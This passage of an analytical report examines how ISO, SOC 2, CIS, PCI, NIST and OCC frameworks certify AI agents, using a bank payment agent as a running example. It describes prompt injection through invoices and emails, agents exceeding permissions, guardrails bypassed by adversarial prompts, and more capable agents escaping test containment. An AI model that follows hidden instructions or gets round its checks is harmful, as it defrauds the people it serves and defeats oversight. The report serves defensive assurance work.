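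It is much harder to verify that the bank identified every risk. Suppose its assessment covers duplicate payments, wrong amounts and system failures, but not instructions hidden in invoices. The documents are all in order and the standard's list of threats doesn't include this attack, so only an auditor who already knows about such attacks would notice the omission. The competence rules in ISO/IEC 42006 should help, but auditors' knowledge also goes out of date.

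Surveillance audits are also a year apart, so if the supplier changed the model a week after the auditor left, almost 12 months could pass before an outsider checked whether the bank had reassessed it. Even if the bank does reassess, it may be unable to act on what it finds. Annex B advises companies to require corrective action from a supplier whose AI doesn't perform as intended, but a small bank has little influence over a large AI developer, as many companies had already found with cloud providers.

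Like the duty to assess risks in ISO/IEC 27001, the duty to reassess works best for companies that already understand the technology. For other companies, a certificate can show that a reassessment took place without showing that it was done well. A customer could judge its quality by reading the impact assessment, but the standard lets the company decide who sees it.

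## How the older security frameworks are adding AI

A company that buys an AI product will probably receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from the supplier rather than a document written for AI. ControlForge's *SOC 2* (2026), a guide from a compliance vendor, describes SOC 2 as "effectively mandatory" for software firms that sell to large American companies. ISO/IEC 27001 has far more certificates than ISO/IEC 42001. Neither fact is specific to AI products, but AI suppliers mostly sell to the same customers. The owners of the older frameworks have begun to cover AI, almost entirely through companion guidance.

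### What a SOC 2 report covers for an AI product

Suppose the bank bought its payment agent from a small software company, which supplies a clean Type 2 SOC 2 report. The auditor has probably tested whether the company closed the accounts of employees who left, had a second engineer approve each code change, and reviewed its hosting provider's security. These controls matter as much for AI as for other software, since a former employee whose password still works could redirect payments.

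The same report could be accurate while the agent fails in ways the auditor never examined. A fraudster might hide an instruction in an invoice, and the agent might follow it without anyone breaking into an account. The agent might have a tool for editing suppliers' bank details when it only needs to read them. Or the developer of the underlying model might release a new version that approves invoices the old one would have queried. In that case the software company hasn't changed its own code, so there may be nothing in its change records for the auditor to sample. If the report carves out the model developer, the auditor hasn't examined the developer either.

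The criteria are general enough to include controls on all of this. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* advises companies to fit AI risks into the existing criteria, starting with the requirement to assess risks. But management chooses the controls, and a company that hasn't thought about hidden instructions won't choose a control for them. The auditor may not notice the gap, and KPMG lists the audit team's competence among the things to consider when a client uses AI.

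The bank can check whether the report covers the agent by searching the report's list of tests for anything about prompts, tools or model versions. If it finds nothing, the report is evidence about the company's general security, not the agent's behaviour. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate has the same limits and doesn't come with a list of tests to search.

By early December 2026, the additions stood as follows.

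| Framework | Latest addition on AI | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIS Controls | Three companion guides | April 2026 | Guidance |
| PCI DSS | *Security Considerations for AI Systems* | October 2026 | Guidance |
| SOC 2 | New criteria and points of focus | October 2026 | Draft core text, with the AI material in optional points of focus |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems | Still a draft in 2025 | Guidance |
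| NIST's security catalogues | Control overlays and the Cyber AI Profile | Drafts in February 2026 | Guidance |

### CIS and its three guides

CIS (2026) released its three guides on 20 April, co-written with the security companies Astrix and Cequence. They cover large language models, agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface through which models call tools and fetch data, which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in 2024. TechInformed reports that the guides adapt version 8.1 of the CIS Controls. As with the cloud in 2019, the guides go through the existing controls one by one. CIS says they record how each safeguard applies and where its old assumptions fail.

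CIS divided the guidance because an attack can pass through several parts of a system. With the fraudulent invoice, the company can filter the invoice's text before the model reads it, limit what the agent may decide to do, and have the payment system check the resulting request. Each guide deals mainly with one of these defences, and CIS warns that none is enough alone.

The MCP guide's main principle is that a request from a model "is not an authorization decision". If the agent requests a €50,000 payment, the payment system should check whose identity the request carries, whether the credential is valid and whether it permits a payment of that size. These checks still work when the model is following a hidden instruction, but they don't stop a fraudulent payment within the agent's limits, so the bank also needs the other defences.

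### From an employee's account to an agent's credentials

Safeguard 5.1 of the CIS Controls calls for an inventory of all the accounts a company manages, listing at least a person's name, a username, start and stop dates and a department for each. The company also confirms at least once a quarter that every active account is authorised. Safeguard 5.5 adds an inventory of service accounts, listing an owner, a review date and a purpose for each.

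An agent fits the second list better than the first, but not perfectly. The bank's agent might use a service account in the payment system, an API key (a secret string that identifies a program) to reach the model, and an OAuth token (a permission to act on a user's behalf) to read the mailbox where invoices arrive. CIS groups all three under "non-human identities". If the bank lists only the service account, it may forget to cancel the other two when it shuts the agent down. A more useful inventory would list each credential with the agent that uses it, the person responsible, what it permits and how to cancel it.

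A reviewer could test this inventory by asking the payment, email and model providers for their lists of active credentials and checking for any the bank has missed. The comparison might also reveal agents that nobody approved. In a Cloud Security Alliance study cited by TechInformed, 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents, and only 31% had formally adopted a policy on agents.

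Even a complete inventory can become misleading when an account's abilities change. According to TechInformed, an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio gets the tools that a connected MCP server publishes, and later updates to those tools carry over automatically. If the server's operator adds a tool for editing bank details, the agent may become able to edit them while its inventory entry stays the same.

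CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* describes a remedy in which a company records which tools each server offers, watches for changes and blocks new tools by default. CIS writes that the guide "requires" these steps, but companion guidance isn't binding. A company could implement every safeguard in version 8.1, as written, without taking these steps.

### When vendors help write the guidance

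Astrix, which sells security for non-human identities, contributed its knowledge of identities and credentials to the guides. Cequence, which sells security for APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, worked on what AI systems can access and do. Each company therefore helped write advice about the problem its own products address.

There are good reasons to involve them, since few people outside such companies have seen many agents in use, and waiting for disinterested experts could have taken years. Docker's staff also helped with the first CIS Benchmark for Docker. Much of what CIS has published about the MCP guide is ordinary security advice, such as encrypting connections, granting as little access as possible and checking where software came from. A company could follow a lot of it with tools it already owns.

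Vendors' interests are more likely to affect how much attention each problem gets. For example, neither company specialises in testing whether a model still behaves well after an update, so readers should check how thoroughly the guides cover that subject. CIS is promoting its own work when it promises "full coverage without duplication or gaps", which is a strong claim about a technology this new.

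While the guides are optional, a company can ignore a recommendation it finds self-serving. It would lose that freedom if customers or insurers wrote the guides into their contracts, or if CIS moved the advice into its core text. Before moving the advice, CIS should seek comments from the vendors' competitors and from companies that use agents without buying special products for them. It could also check that companies have more than one way to meet each recommendation.

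### PCI SSC on AI in assessments

The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) has published guidance on both assessors' use of AI and AI systems in the businesses they assess, two subjects that are easy to confuse. It started with a blog post on AI's risks, Jamieson's (2024) *AI and Payments*, published on 6 February 2024. Wolf & Company's *What the PCI Security Standards Council's AI Guidance Means for Assessors* dates the council's first formal guidance to 17 March 2025.

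Under PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), assessors may use AI to search logs, transcribe interviews and draft reports if they tell the client and obtain consent, but they may not let it decide whether a company meets a requirement. A qualified person must compare the AI's text with the raw evidence, which would help protect against reports that merely repeat a template.

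The guidelines also cover companies that use their own AI tools to monitor compliance. An assessor can't rely on such a tool to evaluate the evidence and must still take samples, examine systems and interview staff. None of this helps a merchant secure an AI agent, and the council says the guidelines don't change how any security requirement applies.

### PCI SSC on AI in payment systems

Later in 2025, on 11 September, Jamieson (2025) posted *AI Principles*, PCI SSC's advice for merchants. Only one principle is a "must": AI systems have to comply with the PCI requirements that already apply. The others describe what AI systems should, should not or may do. Companies should give an AI system its own credentials, make sure they can switch it off easily, and consider it a potential "malicious insider" when planning for incidents. They should not put it in charge of tasks that require someone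 to accept formal responsibility, such as guarding encryption keys.

Many of the principles refer to an existing requirement. The advice on logging, for instance, refers to Requirement 10 but goes further by recommending that companies record the system's prompts and reasoning where possible. An investigator would need much of this to find out why an agent made a payment.

On 8 October 2026, the council announced a longer document, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. Assessors and the council's Board of Advisors helped develop it, according to IT Business Net's *PCI SSC Publishes Additional Guidance on Securing AI in Payment Environments* (2026). Malone writes in *Just Published* that it also covers defending ordinary systems against attackers who use AI.

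According to *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026), the council recommends that companies keep an inventory of models, versions, hosting and connections, and test whether anyone can get around the safeguards before testing most other features. It also advises against letting one AI system combine access to sensitive data, a way to communicate with outsiders and unrestricted input from untrusted sources.

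Consider a shop whose refund agent reads customers' emails, looks up their card numbers and sends replies. A thief could email an instruction to list recent card numbers, and the agent might reply with them. The council suggests dividing such work between agents with different permissions. One agent could read the email and pass on only an order number and an amount, while a second looks up the card and makes the refund but never reads or sends email. The thief's instruction then reaches only the agent that has no card data. (The first agent could still pass on a false order number, so the shop would have to check that the refund matches a real order.)

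The document describes two ways to supervise agents. A person can approve each task, or the agent can act alone within limits while the company monitors it. If the agent acts alone, the company should define in advance what it may do, when to shut it down and how to reverse its changes. If an agent can read unencrypted card data, the council wants explicit human approval for any action involving that data.

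PCI DSS doesn't mention AI by name (the blog post *AI and PCI DSS* notes this of version 4), and the standard takes precedence over the new guidance. An assessor can therefore enforce only some of this advice. If the refund agent needs one record at a time but can read the whole card database, the assessor can fail the shop under Requirement 7, which limits access to what a job needs. If the agent does need the data, the emails and the replies, the assessor can recommend dividing the work, but the shop can refuse and probably still pass.

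### SOC 2 gets a draft

SOC 2 is the closest of the older frameworks to changing its core text. In late October 2026 the AICPA published an exposure draft that would revise the criteria, which it had left unchanged in 2022. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft would merge overlapping criteria, remove unnecessary ones and add requirements in areas that need more attention.

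The AI material is in new points of focus, which cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. These would address two of the payment agent's three possible failures fairly directly, the hidden instruction and the changed model. The third, an agent with a tool it doesn't need, is mostly a matter of access, which the criteria already cover in general terms.

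However, points of focus are optional, so a supplier could get a clean report under the new criteria without testing its agent against manipulated prompts. The supplier would still find it harder to claim it didn't know about the problem, and an auditor working through the points would have a reason to ask about it.

The AICPA will take comments on the draft until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them early. The consultancy Tevora advises companies not to base major compliance decisions on predictions about new criteria. That is sensible for expensive changes, but a company that sells an agent has good reason to test it against manipulated prompts now, whatever the final criteria are.

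In November the AICPA also asked for comments on proposed updates to the criteria for describing a company's system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). This second proposal may matter just as much to buyers. Readers use the description to see what the auditor examined. If it leaves out the language model inside a product, a buyer can't tell whether the auditor knew the model was there.

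Two other AICPA announcements from October 2026 don't change SOC 2. One is a practice aid on AI for auditors of financial statements (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The other, reported on 19 October, is a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). A supplier with an ordinary SOC 2 report has not gone through the combined review, so a buyer should ask which of the two the supplier has.

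### ISO's guidance and NIST's drafts

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has no control specific to AI, so an auditor examining an AI product has to use the general controls on access, suppliers, cloud services and software development. SC 27, the committee responsible for the standard, has worked on ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. The guidance was still a draft in 2025.

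ISO/IEC 27090 could help a company that doesn't know what can go wrong with a language model. But like ISO/IEC 27017 for the cloud, it is optional for anyone seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

NIST is adapting two security documents, separately from its AI Risk Management Framework. One is SP 800-53, the catalogue from which FedRAMP selects its security controls for cloud services. NIST is writing AI overlays for it, which are sets of relevant controls with guidance on how to apply them. KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in February that NIST had released a discussion draft with an overview (IR 8605) and an overlay on using and fine-tuning predictive AI (IR 8605A). That overlay applies to systems such as models that score loan applications, but it doesn't cover how a bank should control an AI agent that sends money.

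The other document is the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of security outcomes. The framework's Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) was an initial preliminary draft in February 2026. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome in the framework, it suggests what to consider and proposes a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational).

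Some of the suggestions are specific enough to test. A company should give AI systems their own identities and credentials, and its incident plans should include ways to disable a model's autonomy and restore an earlier, validated version. A reviewer could ask the bank to switch its agent back to last month's model in a test system. If the supplier no longer offers that model, the bank will find out before an emergency that it can't restore it.

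The profile will be voluntary, but KPMG thinks regulators may use it as a benchmark for reasonable care. A company that ignored it could then have to explain why after a breach.

### A bank regulator that didn't wait

The OCC, a US bank regulator, issued its framework for examining banks' use of AI on 4 November 2026, without waiting for ISO, NIST or anyone else to finish a standard. Its principles for managing model risk, published in a bulletin earlier that year, apply only to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so examiners had less guidance on the newest systems.

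The OCC framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners can rate a system by how much harm it could do and how much power the bank has given it, rather than by how technically sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start transactions may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

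An examiner reviewing the payment agent might begin by asking what the bank allows it to do, who can suspend it and whether the bank has tested suspending it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document a system's purpose and limits before using it and again after a "material change". A new version of the underlying model could well be a material change. The framework also distinguishes between a person who approves each action and a person who watches the system and can step in. If the agent makes thousands of payments an hour, the examiner can ask whether the person watching could realistically stop a bad one.

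The OCC's framework sets no enforceable requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks don't have to assess themselves against it, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. But it carries more weight than most companion guidance because the examiners who use it already have power over banks. The OCC didn't need a catalogue that named the cloud to penalise Capital One for poor risk assessment there, and it could also penalise a bank that loses control of an AI agent.

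The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, which it can do without an international vote or a transition period. The OCC prepared the text with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

Other regulators could copy this approach, but it is a poor substitute for a report that customers can read. Bank examinations are confidential, so a business that relies on the bank's payment agent will not see what the examiner found. The framework also applies mainly to the bank, which has to get answers from the software company that built the agent.

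## Whether AI repeats the earlier pattern

So far, AI has repeated about half of the earlier pattern. Framework owners published guidance on AI years sooner than they did on the cloud. But they have hardly changed the texts that assessors test against, and companies that sell AI agents mostly cite general security certificates. Dates alone don't show whether this is an improvement, because AI also changes faster than the cloud did.

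### The dates side by side

The table gives each lag in years from commercial release, counted from the releases of Amazon's EC2 (August 2006), the first iPhone (June 2007), Docker (March 2013) and ChatGPT (November 2022). Agents have no single release date, so their count starts in November 2024 with the release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface many of them use to call tools. An empty cell means the event has not happened. "At most" means an earlier edition may already have named the technology.

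| Technology | Framework | Guidance lag | Text lag | Binding lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | PCI DSS | 4.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Cloud | ISO/IEC 27001 | about 8 | 16.2 | 19.2 |
| Cloud | CIS Controls | 12.5 | 14.8 | voluntary |
| Mobile devices | PCI DSS | about 5 | 14.8 at most | 16.8 at most |
| Mobile devices | ISO/IEC 27001 | below zero | below zero | below zero |
| Mobile devices | CIS Controls | over 8 | 8.3 at most | voluntary |
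| Containers | PCI DSS | 5.1 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Generative AI | NIST AI framework | 1.7 | 0.2 | voluntary |
| Generative AI | PCI DSS | 2.8 | | |
| Generative AI | CIS Controls | 3.4 | | voluntary |
| Generative AI | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | drafts in 2025 | | |
| Agents | CIS Controls | 1.4 | | voluntary |
| Agents | NIST AI framework | 1.9 | | voluntary |
| Agents | PCI DSS | 1.9 | | |

Guidance now follows new technology sooner. CIS took 12.5 years to publish a guide to the cloud, about 41 months for language models and about 17 months for MCP. The PCI council was quicker than CIS on the cloud but has improved less since. NIST's profile on generative AI came about 20 months after ChatGPT. NIST's entry for agents overstates its speed, because it refers to the October 2026 practices, which deal only with incidents. In August 2026, an agent profile of the NIST framework existed only as a proposal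 from outside NIST, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

The empty cells are harder to interpret because ChatGPT came out only four years ago. In August 2010, four years after EC2 launched, CIS, ISO and the PCI council had published neither guidance nor core text on the cloud. The missing core text on AI is therefore not yet late by the standard of the cloud. CIS would have to leave AI out of its core text until the second half of 2037 to be as slow as it was with the cloud.

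The 0.2 years for NIST's core text, by contrast, understates the lag, because NIST had nearly finished the framework when ChatGPT came out and the text mentions generative models only in passing. The next core text to change will probably be SOC 2's. Its draft criteria would apply about five years after ChatGPT's release, and their AI material is optional.

Counting from commercial release also favours AI, because companies adopted it so quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from June and July 2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That was about eight months after MCP's release and nine months before CIS published its guide. EC2 did not gain customers that quickly in its first year. Still, even counting from November 2011, when merchants and banks were asking for help with cloud,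 CIS took more than seven years, about twice as long as for language models.

### Counting in model releases

Seventeen months is quick for a control catalogue but slow compared with AI development. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) puts the median time between a lab's model releases at 2.57 to 4.75 months, depending on the lab. Dividing a lag by these figures gives a rough count of the models one lab releases during that lag.

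| Interval | Months | Releases by the slowest lab | Releases by the fastest lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two ISO surveillance audits | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| MCP to its CIS guide | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| ChatGPT to the NIST profile | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Transition period for ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | 36 | 8 | 14 |
| ChatGPT to the CIS guides | 41 | 9 | 16 |

These counts assume a constant pace and give minor releases the same weight as major ones. But they show why a shorter lag can still leave many models uncovered. CIS released its guides on 20 April 2026. Four days later, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers and the Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how far academic evaluations trail the newest models.

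Guidance also ages after publication. NIST published its profile in July 2024, and it was still the current edition in early December 2026. In those 28 months, a single lab would have released 6 to 11 models.

However, other technologies also have many releases. Kubernetes released a version every four months and went through more than 20 before PCI DSS named containers. An AI release can change more, since a new model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, whereas a new version of Kubernetes may move a setting or close a loophole.

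The research group Epoch AI tracks AI capability with an index that combines models' results on many tests. *Frontier Lag* estimates that the best models gained about 12.5 points a year on this index between March 2023 and April 2026. At that rate, they gained roughly 18 points between MCP's release and its CIS guide. For comparison, the median academic paper in the study tested a model about 10 points behind the best one.

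How much this matters depends on the subject of the guidance. Advice about access can stay valid through many model releases. The MCP guide's main principle, that a request from a model doesn't authorise anything, applies however capable the model is. A finding about a model's behaviour may be out of date after one release. NIST, for example, limited its profile's conclusion about biological attacks to the models of the time.

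*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that a standard must either update its requirements as fast as the technology changes or keep them abstract, with phrases such as "best practices" that give auditors little to test. This is true of requirements for the model, but requirements for the systems around it can be both specific and durable. For example, a standard can require the payment system to enforce a maximum payment.

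### Scoring the gaps

An early document can still leave out a lot. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much is missing from three documents: the NIST framework, the AI and data protection toolkit from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and ALTAI, an AI self-assessment list from a European Commission expert group.

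Five researchers used a line-by-line method adapted from the one Stevens and colleagues had applied to older standards. They recorded every passage that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written, and rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a selection weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a concern was kept only if at least three of them supported it.

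| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Published gap | Share calculated from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 69.23% | 62.8% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 75.00% | 60.7% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 80.00% | 63.3% |

The abstract reports that NIST leaves 69.23% of the identified risks "unaddressed". The formula counts a concern as unaddressed if the researchers rated it high or extremely high. The percentage doesn't measure coverage, because the list contains only faults and leaves out everything the framework handles well. The published figures also don't match the paper's own ratings, which give almost the same share for all three documents and so don't support ranking the ICO toolkit last. One of the paper's tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The abstract of the July 2025 revision repeats the original percentages.

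Two of the other scores are no better. One is each document's average "root cause" score. The researchers divided the total risk among the causes of the faults, such as vague wording, and averaged the shares. Because the shares always add up to 1, the average depends only on the number of causes, however serious the faults are. It is 0.25 for the two documents with four causes and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three.

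The other score is meant to show exposure to attack. For each cause, the researchers multiplied its share of the document's faults by its share of the risk, and added the results. A document scores highly when most of its faults have the same cause, as 19 of ALTAI's 28 do. ALTAI's score of 0.51, the worst of the three, therefore reflects how concentrated its faults are rather than how many ways in attackers have.

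The list of faults is more useful than the scores. In the NIST framework, 32 of the 78 concerns involved poorly defined processes, such as how to retire a third party's system. Another 20 involved ambiguous terms such as "acceptable limits". These resemble the loose wording that Stevens and colleagues found in older standards. The study ended in May 2024, before NIST published its profile on generative AI, and it did not examine ISO/IEC 42001.

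*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information, scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. In one threat, five agents each ask a person to approve a step, and the person starts approving requests without reading them. In another, an attacker sends a request on a Friday to a system that approves anything left unanswered for two hours.

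The framework from the software security organisation OWASP scored highest, at 65.3%, and the NIST framework scored 48.7%. Both scores are probably too high, because the reported averages fit a scale from 1 to 3, with each percentage calculated as a share of 3. A framework that covered nothing would therefore still score 33%. On a scale starting at zero, OWASP would score about 48% and NIST about 23%.

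However, the threat list was biased against the NIST framework. The researchers had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 candidate threats and told it to explain how each differed from risks already documented in publications such as that framework. A framework will score badly against threats selected because it doesn't cover them. The first expert review also relied on a single certified professional.

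Neither study offers a percentage that a buyer should rely on. Less numerical reviews support the narrower conclusion that specific requirements are missing. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST documents clarify what to govern, but not where a system should check an approval limit or how to block an unsafe action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds no certification requirements for MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents.

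Older catalogues may cover more than these reviews suggest. *SentinelAgent* (2026) matches 20 controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, to the risks of agents delegating work to one another. For example, it applies the control on managing accounts as a requirement to keep a register of agents. Much of the gap is therefore uncertainty about how old controls apply, which guidance can resolve without a new edition. Companies faced the same kind of uncertainty when they first had to list short-lived cloud servers.

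### Certificates for companies, few documents for agents

Staufer and colleagues examined coverage by recording what the companies that sell agents publish. Their index describes 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, and they looked for 45 pieces of information on each.

| What the index found in public | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | 25 |
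| Some information about testing by third parties | 7 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety document (system card) for the agent itself | 4 |

Four of the five agents without a documented standard came from Chinese companies. Only one of the 25 agents from other companies lacked one. Safety documents were scarce even for highly autonomous agents, where they mattered most. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* counts 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of them had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

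The researchers used mostly public information, so a company may have tested its agent thoroughly and not published the results. A company that lists a standard on its website may also not be fully certified. But a buyer usually starts with the same public information, and the difference between 25 and 4 is too large for a few errors to explain.

HubSpot, which sells business software, has a platform called Breeze that, for example, lets customers build agents by filling in templates. By default, a person must approve an agent's actions, but agents that start automatically, such as when a customer record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot documents SOC 2 compliance and a penetration test by an outside company, but not the test's method or results. The index found no documented way to stop a Breeze agent. One may well exist, but a buyer can't learn this from the public documents, and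 a clean SOC 2 report might not mention it.

Dropbox was in a similar position in 2014. General certificates are also imperfect evidence of general security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the American software company SolarWinds held ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 attestations the whole time its software build system was compromised.

### Four claimed differences from the cloud

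People who expect AI to be harder to certify than the cloud usually give four reasons. Cloud computing had some of the same problems.

The first difference is that a model learns its behaviour from data, whereas an engineer configures a firewall. An auditor can read a firewall's settings, but no setting guarantees that a bank's payment agent will follow an instruction never to pay an unknown supplier. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), the same model can also produce different outputs from the same input. An auditor who finds a secure template for cloud servers can expect its copies to start out secure, but can't assume from one good answer that a model's next answer will be good.

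Suppose the agent wrongly pays 1 in 100 fraudulent invoices. If an auditor tests it on 25 of them, the sample size A-LIGN used for staff handbooks at ANS, the agent has a 78% chance of passing every test. The auditor would need 299 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to invoices like the ones in the sample. The cloud did not have this problem, but auditors have met a similar one with people, whose behaviour they also have to sample. This difference from the cloud applies only to the model, because engineers still configure the agent's permissions and payment limits.

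Models also change while a certificate is valid, as cloud services did. Amazon added services between audits, and companies that used containers replaced them daily. Cloud customers could also see little of their provider's updates. AI makes the problem worse because a cloud provider normally tries to keep a service working the same way after an update, while a developer releases a new model so that it will behave differently. Changes can also be less obvious than a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions further training, changes to how several copies of a model work together, and adjustments that make a model cheaper to run. Any of these could end the "shelf life" of an earlier assessment. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change may cost too much, so a standard has to specify which changes require it.

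The third reason is that tests of AI are immature, as tests of the cloud were for about a decade. The PCI council, for example, did not describe how to sample short-lived servers until 2018. For advanced AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluations almost always take place under confidential contracts that the parties negotiate case by case, which makes it hard to compare two developers' results.

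Developers who can see a test's questions can train a model to do well on them. Keeping the questions private is an obvious solution, but it can have side effects. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of AI developers, customers, regulators and investors, and found that private questions brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further apart on a few. They treat these findings as hypotheses to investigate, because a simulation's results depend on its assumptions. Tests of AI may well mature as tests of the cloud did, but AI evaluators keep getting new questions, while cloud assessors could spend years on a stable one, whether one customer can reach another's data.

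The fourth reason is that AI capability grows, which has no close precedent in the cloud. Rented servers became much faster between 2006 and 2016, but they did not gain the ability to look for ways around their own firewalls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. It gives the example of rules that require extra risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers can now also improve results by using more computing each time a model runs, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. In Bennett Moses's classification, such a rule now misses things it should include.

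A certified company's controls can therefore become inadequate even if nobody changes them. An isolated test environment that contained last year's agent may not contain this year's. This is the strongest of the four reasons to expect AI to be harder than the cloud, and it makes a three-year certificate harder to justify.

### A proof about guardrails

Some argue that certifying an AI system once is a mistake in principle, based mainly on a mathematical proof. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Apostol Vassilev (2026) extends to AI a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. NIST, where Vassilev is a senior scientist, summarises the result as showing that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and monitors that keep an AI system within its owner's policy, and an adversarial prompt is an input written to get around them.

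The proof treats the guardrails as a program that checks proofs, and shows that this program cannot establish some truths about forbidden prompts.

1. If prompts can be any length, the policy forbids infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "no program of *n* bits or fewer prints prompt *x*". Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
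3. Suppose the guardrails could verify this statement for at least one forbidden prompt.
4. Someone could then write a program that tries every forbidden prompt with every possible proof, in order of length, and prints the first prompt for which the guardrails accept the proof. The only part of this program that depends on *n* is the number itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write.
5. If the rest of the program takes 1,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program is about 1,020 bits long. It has just printed a prompt that supposedly no program of up to a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails cannot verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

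Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this last step is looser than the rest of the argument. The formal result limits what guardrails can prove about a prompt's complexity, and they could block a prompt without proving how complex it is. For example, guardrails that refused every prompt would stop every attack, although the product would be useless. The practical conclusion depends more on empirical evidence, such as a large public competition cited by Vassilev in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded nearly every time.

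Real systems limit prompt length, so Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for them. These limits still allow too many prompts for testing to help. Even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives more than 10¹⁴³ possible 100-character prompts, and many current models accept prompts thousands of times longer.

The proof doesn't establish how often guardrails fail. It is consistent with an agent that falls for one attack in ten or one in ten billion, a difference that would matter a great deal to a bank. It also doesn't provide attackers with a method for finding a prompt that works. Defenders can still make attacks harder by looking for new ones and updating the guardrails, although each update produces another fixed set of guardrails.

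An assessor therefore can't honestly certify that an agent resists all adversarial prompts. They can report that the agent resisted a particular set of attacks on a particular date, and that the company keeps looking for new ones. The report becomes less informative each time someone discovers another attack, even if the agent stays the same.

Certification never guaranteed that ordinary software was immune to attack either, since that software also has flaws nobody has found. Vassilev thinks the important difference is cost. Finding and using an unknown flaw in traditional software has often required the resources of a state, whereas anyone can write to a language model, and there are practically unlimited ways to hide a harmful request in ordinary language. He thinks the aim should be to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

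Controls that don't have to interpret language, such as the bank's payment limit, are easier to certify because an assessor can run the same test before and after a new model arrives.

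## Forms of assurance that can keep pace with AI

An assessor's description of an AI product can be accurate in January and wrong by April because the developer has changed the product. But a certificate usually rests on several findings, and one change rarely affects all of them. Assessors need to know which findings no longer hold after a change, and recheck those without waiting for the next annual audit.

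### One certificate and three changes

Suppose the software company that built the bank's payment agent obtains a certificate on 1 January. On 1 April it replaces the agent's model. On 1 June it gives the agent two new tools, one for editing suppliers' bank details and one for sending email. On 1 September it replaces the model again, this time with a much more capable one.

| Finding in January | April: new model | June: new tools | September: new model |
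|---|---|---|---|
| The company assesses risks before each major change | True if it did so | True if it did so | True if it did so |
| The agent can only read invoices and request payments | Still true | False | False |
| The payment system blocks payments above €10,000 | Still true | True, but protects less | Worth testing again |
| The agent refused all 299 test invoices containing hidden instructions | Out of date | Out of date | Out of date |
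| Staff can cancel all the agent's credentials within a minute | Probably true | Unknown | Depends on the June check |

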